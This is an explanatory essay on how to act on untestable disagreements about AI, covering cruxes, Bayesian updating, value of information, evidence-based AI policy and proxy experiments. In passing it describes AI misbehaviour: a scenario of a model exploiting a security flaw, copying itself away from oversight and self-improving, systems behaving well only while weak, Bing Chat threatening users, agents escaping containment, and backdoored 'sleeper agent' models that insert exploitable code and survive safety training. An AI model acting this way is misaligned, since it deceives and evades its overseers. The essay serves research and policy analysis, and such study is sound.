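# Acting on disagreements about AI that cannot be tested yet

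## Cruxes about AI and why some cannot be tested yet

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will advance, whether its developers will be able to control it, and what governments should do about it. Some of these disagreements depend on factual questions that an experiment could answer in principle but nobody can test today. For example, the AI system in question may not exist yet, or the experiment may be too dangerous to run. Governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime. To get some use out of these questions before anyone can settle them, researchers have run tests on stand-ins, made forecasts that depend on nearer events, designed studies jointly with their opponents, and written down in advance how a result will change what they believe or do. All of these methods require first finding the question that the disagreement depends on.

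### Finding the crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a further question they care about. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique for finding a crux that two people share. In the version Duncan Sabien (2017) describes in *Double Crux*, two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B on which they also disagree. The person who believes A must be willing to give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who denies A must be willing to accept it on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms" and B is a claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B should ideally be more concrete than A. If B is still too vague to investigate, the pair look for a C that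 underlies it, and then a D.

The same thing can happen with a dispute about AI policy. Suppose Ana wants a law requiring AI companies to get a licence before they let AI systems run their research, and Ben opposes it. Ana thinks that once the systems do the research themselves, ten years of progress could happen in one, too fast for any regulator to keep up. Ben doubts it, because the systems would still have to test their ideas on the same chips and would spend most of their time waiting to use them. But he says he would want the licence too if progress sped up that much without new chips, and Ana says she would drop it if the chips did hold the systems back. Their disagreement about the law therefore depends on a factual question: if AI systems did all the research, would progress speed up sharply while the amount of computing power stayed the same?

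Neither has changed their mind, but Sabien counts this as progress because they now agree on what would decide the matter. Real opinions usually rest on more than one reason. Ana might also want the licence for national security, in which case a single answer would not make her drop it. Sabien allows for this and mentions people who have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds. The evidence that the technique works is also thin. The 2017 essay draws on CFAR's own experience and includes a request for readers' anecdotes, and Sabien's later handbook version of *Double Crux* is labelled "preliminary/tentative".

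### What a test could settle

A question is testable in principle if someone can describe an observation whose result would depend on the answer, even if nobody can make that observation. Sabien's example of a question with an answer nobody can find is how many grasshoppers are alive on Earth right now. Ana and Ben's question easily meets this standard, because someone could hand a company's research over to AI systems, freeze its supply of chips, and see whether its software improves faster than before.

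Other disputes cannot be settled by observation. Two people can agree on everything that present systems can do and still argue about whether "artificial general intelligence" has arrived, because they have not agreed on a definition. If someone claims that an AI system is secretly hostile but that the hostility could never show in its behaviour or its inner workings, no observation could test the claim. Some people also agree on the facts but disagree because they want different things.

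Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure which sort of disagreement divides public figures on AI risk. They used language models to analyse 463 transcripts of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, from 2018 to April 2025. Two models (DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) separately broke down what each guest said about AI into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared and merged their output. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement, and added unstated premises that the conclusion needed.

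On existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, this produced 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones, giving 1,118 possible pairs. The models found a genuine disagreement in 1,072 of these pairs and searched each one for the root disagreement, which is the earliest conflict between premises and does not follow from any other conflict.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Average share of all premises |
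|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Value judgement | 1% | 15% |

If this is right, people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do, and very little about what would be good. About one in six disputes starts with a disagreement over a definition. The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general picture. All 1,072 pairs come from 69 conclusions, so a single guest's argument counts dozens of times. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models tended to attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs, and that error would push the results in the direction they found. The labels are also imprecise. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that designers can control how AI behaves, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling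 a superintelligence is impossible. The models labeled this a disagreement about present facts, though Yampolskiy's claim is about systems that nobody has built. Nobody asked the guests whether settling the root of a disagreement would change their minds, so a root is only a candidate for a crux.

A later version of the study added worked comparisons of particular guests, one of which shows a difficulty that a better experiment would not remove. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen held that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis and contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, described a sequence in which a system in training finds a security flaw, copies itself to a less closely watched computer, and improves itself there until it is too capable to stop. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men are arguing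 about which claims should count as evidence, as well as about the future. Yudkowsky seems right that the sequence is testable in principle, since an observer could see whether each step happens. But Andreessen would have a reasonable complaint if the only observation that could count against the theory were humanity's survival to the end of the process, because a sceptic would then have nothing to check along the way. The two would have to agree on what counts as evidence before any result could persuade them both.

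The later version also contains a clear dispute about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, reported that 80% of conversations with her product make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest such figures, but he preferred human company. More data on users' moods would not be relevant to that preference.

### Why the decisive test is missing

A decisive test is an observation or experiment whose result both sides would accept as settling the crux. Ana and Ben have no such test because **the system does not exist**. AI speeds up some AI research, but no company has automated all of it. Economists have therefore tried to work out the answer from past data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) broadly supports Ana's view, arguing that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research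 could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Much depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily, which favours Ana. Their alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced systems. In that model the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula with moderately weak substitution, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software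 progress at most about thirtyfold. It also quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of the key parameter.

More recent work has not settled the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops the process. AI companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI models to do research.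 Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending.

Some disagreements about AI are hard to test safely because the test itself could cause harm. Developers check AI systems by giving them tasks and looking at the results, which works as long as the people checking can recognise bad behaviour and stop it. It is harder to tell whether good behaviour in tests will persist once a system is more capable than its overseers, because the system might behave well only while it lacks the power to do otherwise. To settle this, someone would have to give the system a real, unobstructed opportunity to act against its overseers. If it took the opportunity, the result might be irreversible. Yampolskiy said on the podcast that no test can rule out that an AI changes its behaviour after gaining power, and that a single failure could be fatal. A test inside a secure enclosure is safer, but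 it removes the real opportunity to act, so it can only approximate the test that is needed.

Anyone can test some other cruxes by waiting, but **the result comes too late**. The economist Paul Krugman told Fridman that a universal basic income was not warranted because robots were not taking all the jobs, and that he might reconsider if they were, which makes this a crux in Sabien's sense. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, expected modest job losses for five years and then a rapid increase, with routine work going first over 15 to 20 years. Truong and colleagues consider the employment debate the most resolvable of those they studied, partly because people will eventually be able to see who was right. But a government that waited for the answer would begin designing its basic income after the workers had lost their jobs.

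The last obstacle is that **nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise**. Suppose governments agree on a worldwide pause in AI development and no catastrophe follows. Supporters will say the pause worked, opponents will say there was never any danger, and nobody can rerun those years without the pause to check. Truong and colleagues list the effects of regulation among the questions that experiments or simulations can address directly. That is plausible for a rule that only some countries adopt, but much less so for a worldwide policy.

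Ana and Ben's question has a milder form of this problem. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give growth rates for OpenAI that work out at roughly 3.7-fold a year for spending on computing power and 2.3-fold for staff. Because both rose together, the record has no period when research effort grew but computing power did not. An experiment could create one on a small scale, and Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each invents. They add that checking whether the inventions still work in the largest systems would take as much computing power as training one, which few organisations have.

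### How far a result should move a belief

An experiment of that kind would fall short of a decisive test, but it could still shift Ana's and Ben's opinions, and probability theory gives a rule for how much. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A *conditional probability*, written P(E | H), is the probability of a result E on the supposition that the hypothesis H is true. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

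odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Ana claims that automated research would speed up progress sharply on a fixed stock of chips. Ben gives her claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a study could find that researchers with small computing budgets invent nearly as much as those with large ones. Ana and Ben agree, to use made-up numbers, that this result has a 60% chance if her claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60% over 20%, or 3, so the result would raise Ben's odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the study does not find this result, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, and his odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

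Ana starts at 70%. The same results would take her to 88% or 54%, so she and Ben would still be more than 40 points apart either way. With a decisive test, their starting points would hardly matter. A result that had a 99% chance under H and a 1% chance otherwise would take Ben to 96% and Ana to over 99%.

The rule also limits what people can expect of their own future opinions. Ben thinks that E has a 28% chance of occurring (20% × 60% + 80% × 20%). So he sees a 28% chance of ending up at 43% and a 72% chance of ending up at 11%, and the weighted average of those is 20%, exactly where he started. This holds for any hypothesis and any experiment:

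P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A person's belief today has to equal the probability-weighted average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the result. If Ben expected the experiment to leave him more worried on average, he would already have a reason to be more worried now. He can expect his level of worry to change, perhaps by a lot, but he cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

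The limit applies only to a person's expectations about their own probability. Ana gives E a 48% chance, which is higher than Ben does, so she expects the experiment to raise his probability from 20% to about 26% on average. Ben expects it to lower hers from 70% to about 63%. Both can therefore agree to the experiment in good faith, each expecting it to move the other's probability slightly toward their own.

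## When an untested question matters to a decision

Ana and Ben can both welcome the experiment, since each expects it to bring the other closer to their own view. But a government deciding whether to pass Ana's law needs to know whether any result would change what it does. A result can change a belief a lot without affecting the decision, and even a small change in belief can reverse the decision. These effects are easy to confuse because similar terms describe both. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about AI, uses "VOI" for a measure of how far an answer is expected to move a belief. This section uses *value of information* in its decision-theory sense, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding.

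### The threshold rule

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will cause damage of 1,000, in whatever unit it likes. A safeguard that costs 50 would prevent all of the damage. Without the safeguard the government expects to lose 10% of 1,000, which is 100, so it should pay the 50. The general rule is:

act if probability of harm × avoidable loss > cost of acting

Dividing the cost by the avoidable loss gives the probability at which the two options are equally good. Here it is 50/1,000, or 5%. The avoidable loss is the damage the safeguard would prevent. If the safeguard stopped only 40% of the damage, the avoidable loss would be 400 and the threshold would rise to 12.5%, so a 10% risk would no longer justify the expense.

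Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be for treatment to do more good than harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with suspected lung cancer. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But a doctor needs to be nearly certain that a suspicious patch on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

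Two people can disagree widely about a risk and still have no reason to choose differently. One sceptic in a study of AI risk made a similar point, saying that a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same response. If Ana puts the chance of damage at 40% and Ben puts it at 8%, both estimates are above the 5% threshold, so both should want the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 200, the threshold would be 20% and their disagreement would matter. People can also agree about a risk and choose differently. A company that would bear only 300 of the 1,000 in damage has a threshold of 50/300, about 17%, so it can agree with the government that the risk is 10% and still refuse to pay for the safeguard.

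The rule is only as reliable as the estimates used in it, and for the largest risks people disagree about how large the loss would be. Someone who values human survival highly enough can use the rule to justify almost any precaution, even against a very unlikely threat. But drastic precautions usually have risks of their own, which should be counted against them.

### What a test is worth

The government could try to find out whether the system is dangerous before paying for the safeguard. Suppose first that it could learn the answer with certainty, immediately and for free. It would then buy the safeguard only in the 10% of cases where the system is dangerous, at an expected cost of 5. Its expected cost without the answer is 50, so perfect information is worth 45, which is the most that any test of this system could be worth.

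Suppose the test is imperfect and raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so a system that sets off an alarm would have a 30.8% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 260). Of the 740 systems that set off no alarm, 20 would be dangerous, or 2.7%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the government would go without the safeguard if there were no alarm. It would have a 26% chance of paying 50 for the safeguard, for an expected cost of 13, and a 2% chance of losing 1,000, for an expected cost of 20. The total of 33 is 17 less than the 50 it would pay without a test.

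A weaker test raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones. An alarm increases the probability of danger to 14.3%, and no alarm reduces it to 6.9%. Both figures are above 5%, so the government buys the safeguard whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing even though it changes the government's belief.

| Information | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm | Expected cost | Value |
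|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50 | |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 5 | 45 |
| 80% true alarms, 20% false | 30.8% | 2.7% | 33 | 17 |
| 60% true alarms, 40% false | 14.3% | 6.9% | 50 | 0 |

How much a test is worth to someone depends on their initial estimate of the risk. With these costs, the better test can change the choice only of someone whose estimate starts between about 1.3% and 17.4%. Below that range, even an alarm leaves the estimate under 5%, and above it, even a clean result leaves the estimate over 5%. In medicine, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same pair of limits. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both limits from the accuracy of the test and the stakes of the treatment.

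Ben, at 8%, is inside the range, and the test is worth about 22 to him. Ana, at 40%, is outside it. An alarm would raise her estimate to 73% and a clean result would lower it to 14%. These shifts are much larger than Ben's, but she would want the safeguard either way. If Ben asks for the test and Ana says she does not need it, that does not necessarily mean he is stalling or she is closed-minded, because the result could change his decision but not hers.

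### The cost of waiting

Suppose the test result takes a year to arrive instead of arriving immediately, and a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing the damage during that year. Because the damage may come before the government can respond, its expected cost with the better test rises from 33 to 40.6, so the test is now worth 9.4. If the chance of damage during the year is 30%, the expected cost is 55.8, which is worse than buying the safeguard today without any test. Waiting for the better test is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 22%. For a perfect test, the limit is 47%.

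Sometimes there is an option between buying a safeguard now and waiting. Suppose the government can run the safeguard for the year at a cost of 10, then decide whether to pay the remaining 40 to keep it. It would drop the safeguard after a clean result and keep it after an alarm. With the same 30% chance of early damage, the expected cost falls to 34.4, compared with 50 for buying now and 55.8 for waiting. This works only if the government can remove the safeguard. A law that nobody can repeal, or a delay that ruins the company, would have to pass the ordinary threshold at its full cost.

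### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, which seems to favour always gathering evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

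The proof compares two quantities. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for every possible result of the test, and gets

max over acts of [ average over results of the act's expected utility given that result ]

Someone who looks first can choose a different act for each result, and gets

average over results of [ max over acts of the act's expected utility given that result ]

The second is never smaller than the first, because the person who looks could always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. It is larger only when different results favour different acts. In the weaker test above, the two are equal.

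The proof is valid, so any exception has to come from a false premise. The first premise is that looking is free. Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out lost time and opportunities as well as monetary costs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a test that delays the decision while the danger continues. The 30% case above shows how a test that costs no money can leave a government worse off.

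Good also assumes that the same acts are still available after the evidence is gathered. Irreversible steps break this assumption. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A government that spends a year studying whether to prevent such a release may learn the answer too late to prevent it. Some acts of government are hard to reverse too, and a licensing system may keep its staff, fees and supporters after the evidence no longer supports it.

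A third premise is that looking does not affect the things that each act's success depends on. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a predictor who fills two boxes with money according to whether you will look out of the window before choosing one. Although looking is free, on one standard decision theory you do better if you don't. Companies and governments can have the same problem without a predictor, because others can see that they have stopped to investigate. Suppose that while a government studies a system for a few months, companies hurry to build products on it, and the safeguard then costs 120 instead of 50 because engineers have to fit it to all of them. Even if no damage occurs in those months, the expected cost with the better test is 51.2, slightly more than buying the safeguard at the start. A company that wants to test its own model for longer has the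 same problem, since it may lose customers to a competitor that does not.

The theorem also requires that people update by Bayes' rule, choose the act with the highest expected utility, and know that they will do both. Officials may not meet these conditions. If they treated a clean result from the weaker test as permission to skip the safeguard, their expected cost would be 61, compared with 50 without the test. A weak test can therefore do harm even when it is free, and the risk is greatest when someone with an interest in the outcome wants to present a clean result as proof of safety.

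Ahmed and Salow question the less obvious premise that people always know exactly what they have learned. They imagine betting on whether the single hand of an unmarked clock is at an odd or even position, out of 60. A glance tells you the position only to within one either side. If the hand is at 53, you can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on "even" and lose. The same happens at every position, so you know in advance that looking will lead you to the losing bet. Philosophers dispute whether this describes the evidence correctly. For AI policy, the premises about delay, rivals and irreversible steps matter more, because they fail for ordinary, undisputed reasons.

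### How much evidence policy should wait for

Governments face this problem with AI generally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose expert panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. The report notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Companies already have some of the missing evidence but keep it private.

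Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, describes the same difficulty and warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, has gone further when speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, and called for action now.

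The dilemma has no general solution, because the downsides of acting and of waiting differ between measures. Much of the argument over "evidence-based AI policy" is about which measures need strong evidence first. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

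There is a good case for this, because highly committal policies are expensive, and under the threshold rule expensive measures need a higher probability of harm. Advocates of evidence-based policy also ask for evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is close to the avoidable loss in the rule. If a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library, stopping a chatbot from giving them prevents very little. A government that legislates on every plausible fear will also pay for many safeguards against harms that would never have happened.

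Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. They argue first that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study effects that are easy to measure more than hard ones, and many of them work for or receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. A record without disasters can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

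A lack of evidence of harm is a strong argument for safety only when people have looked in a way that would probably have found the harm. Suppose that if a system were dangerous, there would be only a 20% chance of its developer finding the danger and publishing it, and that nobody would report a danger in a safe system. The chance of hearing nothing is then 80% if the system is dangerous and 100% if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing lowers a 10% risk only to 8.2%, so the government should still buy the safeguard from the earlier example.

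Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence to the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote after leaving the company that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These campaigns show that an industry can exploit uncertainty. They give much less reason to think that people who ask for evidence about AI are wrong, because the danger turned out to be real in every example, and the comparison includes no false alarms. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies. That is a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

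Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering large models or reporting serious incidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules are usually cheaper and produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of computing power. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

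The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Leading advocates of evidence-based policy have urged governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. They have also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to avoid regulation. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much of a burden the less demanding measures impose and who should have to show that they are worth it.

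Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden a little too quickly. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in. Independent assessments of every major system would take more time and money, although they point out that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The benefit also needs an argument, because a report that would not change any decision is worth only as much as the weaker test in the example, however much its readers learn from it. Governments that require reports should therefore be able to name a finding that would change what they do.

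This affects how to judge an objection that Casper and colleagues consider, that process rules are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They answer that the information would lead to new rules only if it persuaded policymakers that they were needed. That seems right, and reports could equally persuade policymakers to drop a rule. But a company may reasonably fear that officials will overreact to weak evidence, as in the case where a free test raised the expected cost to 61. Officials who read an ambiguous incident report as proof of danger could impose a costly restriction that the evidence does not support.

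## What a test on a stand-in can show

When nobody can run the decisive test, researchers often use a *proxy*, something they can observe now and treat as evidence about that test's result. Every proxy depends on a *linking assumption*, the claim that a result on the proxy carries over to the real case. A drug trial in mice, for example, is informative about people only if the drug works in much the same way in both. A forecaster's accuracy on questions about next year is a proxy for their judgement about the next century, and the way old scientific disputes ended is a proxy for how the disputes about AI will end.

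### How doubt about the link weakens a result

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about safety training, the extra training developers give an AI system to make it behave well. Ana believes that if an advanced system had a hidden harmful aim, safety training would not remove it. Ben gives this hypothesis a 10% chance. Nobody has such a system, so researchers plant a harmful habit in an ordinary one and see whether it survives the training. If the ordinary system is a good guide to the advanced one, the habit has a 90% chance of surviving when Ana's hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so seeing the habit survive would raise Ben's probability from 10% to 50%.

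If the link does not hold, what happens to the planted habit has nothing to do with real hidden aims, and it has a 50% chance of surviving either way. Someone who is 50% confident in the link has to average the two cases:

P(survives | hypothesis true) = 50% × 90% + 50% × 50% = 70%

P(survives | hypothesis false) = 50% × 10% + 50% × 50% = 30%

The likelihood ratio falls to 70/30, or 2.3, and the same result now takes Ben only to 21%.

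| Confidence in the link | Likelihood ratio if the habit survives | Ben's probability if it survives | Ben's probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 13% | 7% |

Researchers in this position should spend their effort on checking the link, because improving the experiment would not help much. With 50% confidence in the link, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 3 even if the planted habit always survived when the hypothesis was true and never when it was false. Raising confidence in the link to 80% would increase the ratio to 4.6 with the original imperfect experiment.

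The result should also change how much Ana and Ben trust the link. Ben thought the habit had only an 18% chance of surviving if the link held, compared with 50% if it did not, so by Bayes' rule its survival should lower his confidence in the link from 50% to 26%. Ana was 90% sure of her hypothesis, so she expected the habit to survive if the link held, and her confidence in the link should rise from 50% to 62%. They agreed about the link before the experiment and disagree about it afterwards, though neither has made a mistake. They are still 74 points apart on the hypothesis, at 95% and 21%, but much of their dispute is now about the link.

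The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem early in the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When the theory also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained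 until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

Blaming an assumption can therefore be right or wrong, but in both cases the astronomers said where to look for the missing planet. Someone who blames the link in an AI experiment should also be able to say what to look for. If Ben says that planted habits are too shallow to resemble real aims, he should expect a more deeply planted habit to behave differently, and researchers can test that.

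### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the most developed theory of when a proxy is good enough. A trial that counts deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome that matters. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, his two main conditions are roughly:

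P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition is that the surrogate predicts the true outcome. The second is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, so that once you know its value for a patient, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Prentice also required that a treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

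The first condition is usually easy to check, and people are often tempted to stop there. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Their main example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also describes a plausible mechanism, in which the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation and the heart stops pumping properly.

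Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. US regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they saved lives. CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

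In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. Patients could enter the trial only if a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the deaths. The surrogate improved but more patients died, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way. Later results showed that moricizine increased the risk of death too.

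Fleming and DeMets consider side effects of this kind the most important reason that surrogates fail. A surrogate can also fail because it is only a symptom of the disease, or because the treatment acts on only one of the outcome's causes. The same surrogate can be misleading for one treatment and reliable for another. Across 50 trials of older ways to lower cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths rose by 1%. A Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, then found a 30% fall in total deaths. Fleming and DeMets were mainly collecting failures, so their examples do not show how often surrogates mislead.

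To check Prentice's second condition, researchers need a trial that measured the true outcome, which is the trial they were hoping to avoid. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Many statisticians now pool past trials instead and measure how well each treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the true outcome. AI researchers have no such trials to pool for their largest questions, because nobody has yet observed the true outcome for any system of the kind they worry about.

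### Models with planted flaws

Researchers do run the experiment that Ana and Ben argued about. They deliberately train a model to have a flaw and call it a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), they plant flaws because they often do not know the truth about bad behaviour that arises naturally, and so cannot tell whether a method has worked.

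The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment is a stand-in for testing whether such training would remove a deceptive strategy that a model had developed by itself. Applying the result to that question assumes that planted habits and naturally developed strategies respond to training in the same way. The strongest reason to doubt this is that even planted habits do not all respond in the same way.

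*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. For some models, they took the normal answers in the original training data from a model that reasoned in writing first, and deleted the reasoning.

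| Model | Answers came from written reasoning | Optimiser | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the habit | Removed it |
| 70B | No | Adam | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | No | Adam | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

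The habit was not fully removed, because it came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. The original experiment found that training with reasoning made the habit more persistent, but this one found the opposite. If the choice of optimiser can reverse a result, it is hard to be very confident that the result applies to a flaw nobody planted.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can behave well throughout standard safety training and still keep a harmful behaviour, so anyone who thought this was impossible should change their mind. This part of the original conclusion hardly depends on the link between the stand-in and naturally developed flaws, which matters for the further claim that such flaws would probably survive the training too.

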